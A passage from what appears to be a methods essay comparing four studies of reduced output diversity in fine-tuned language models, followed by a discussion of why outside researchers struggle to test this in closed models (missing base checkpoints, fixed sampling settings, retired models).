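| Evidence | janus | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model or earlier checkpoint | Yes, probably not the exact one | No | No | No |
| Sampling settings | Several temperatures | Two | One | One |
| Repeated responses to one prompt | Yes | 50 | 10 | No |
| Across-prompt score | No | Only as a reference point | No | No |
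| Comparison of meaning | By eye | Embeddings | Trained classifier | Grouped claims |
| Quality bar | No | No | Reward model | No |
| Many acceptable answers | Some prompts | Most prompts | Yes | Yes |

Only the oldest and least formal of the four studies includes a base model. The other three support conclusions about how varied fine-tuned models' output is under particular conditions, but they give no direct evidence that fine-tuning reduced that variety. Jiang and colleagues come closest to showing collapse itself, because they collected many responses to each request and tried two quite different decoding rules. They still need a quality measure and a better reference for what counts as similar.

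### What outsiders can't check in closed models

Outside researchers can't compare most closed models before and after fine-tuning, because developers generally don't release the base versions or the checkpoints between stages. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 is no substitute, because the pretraining, the fine-tuning and the software around the model may all have changed.

Sampling settings also cause problems. Anthropic advises API users against setting temperature and top-p together, so Schaeffer and colleagues used temperature 1 alone for Anthropic's models, while the other models in the same pool also had top-p set to 0.9. If a provider fixes all the settings, outsiders cannot tell how much of the repetition a different decoding rule would remove. If the provider also withholds token probabilities, researchers have to estimate the distribution from samples.

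Providers can also retire closed models during a study. Schaeffer and colleagues lost access to two of their 15 models this way between their first round of sampling and a later check on the wording of a prompt.

Researchers can still test a closed model as a product. GPT-5.5's tendency to name Valparaíso is a good candidate, because thousands of cities would be acceptable and it is easy to tell whether two answers are the same. If researchers published their counts, the date and the settings used, they could show that the service nearly always returns one city. They would also need the base model and an account of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to show whether fine-tuning was responsible, and which method.
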